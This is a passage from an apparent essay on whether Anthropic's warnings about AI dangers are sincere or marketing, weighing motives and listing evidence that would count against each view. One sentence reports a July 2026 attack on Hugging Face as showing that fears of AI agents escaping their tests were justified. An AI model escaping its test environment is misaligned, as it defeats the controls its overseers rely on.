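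The accusation that warnings are marketing is somewhat plausible when a company announces a danger and a product on the same day. But many customers don't want a supplier whose product may be dangerous, and warnings invite lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. Scientists who sell no AI models, such as Yoshua Bengio, have given similar warnings. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also showed that at least some fears about AI agents escaping their tests were justified, and OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted that publicity.

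None of this settles what Anthropic's leaders want. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. Anthropic could have both kinds of motive. Even proof of a selfish motive would not show that its warnings are false, since a company that sells smoke alarms may be right about fires. Sacks also has interests, as an investor and as a member of an administration that wanted fewer rules, and they don't show that he is wrong either.

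Each side could say in advance what it would accept as evidence against its own view.

| Possible evidence | Which view it would count against |
|---|---|
| Internal messages discuss using a law to burden smaller rivals | That Anthropic supports regulation for safety |
| Internal messages written long before any launch express the same fears as the public warnings | That the warnings are marketing |
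| Anthropic supports a rule that costs it more than its rivals, and still supports it once it takes effect | That it is seeking regulatory capture |
| Anthropic asks officials in private to weaken rules that it praises in public | That it supports regulation for safety |
| Independent testers repeatedly fail to find dangers that Anthropic announced | That its warnings are careful and honest |
| Independent testers find dangers that Anthropic had played down | That it exaggerates danger to sell its models |

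Some of this evidence should be fairly easy to get. Legislators could publish the letters and draft amendments that companies send them, which would show whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask for the same things in private as they do in public.
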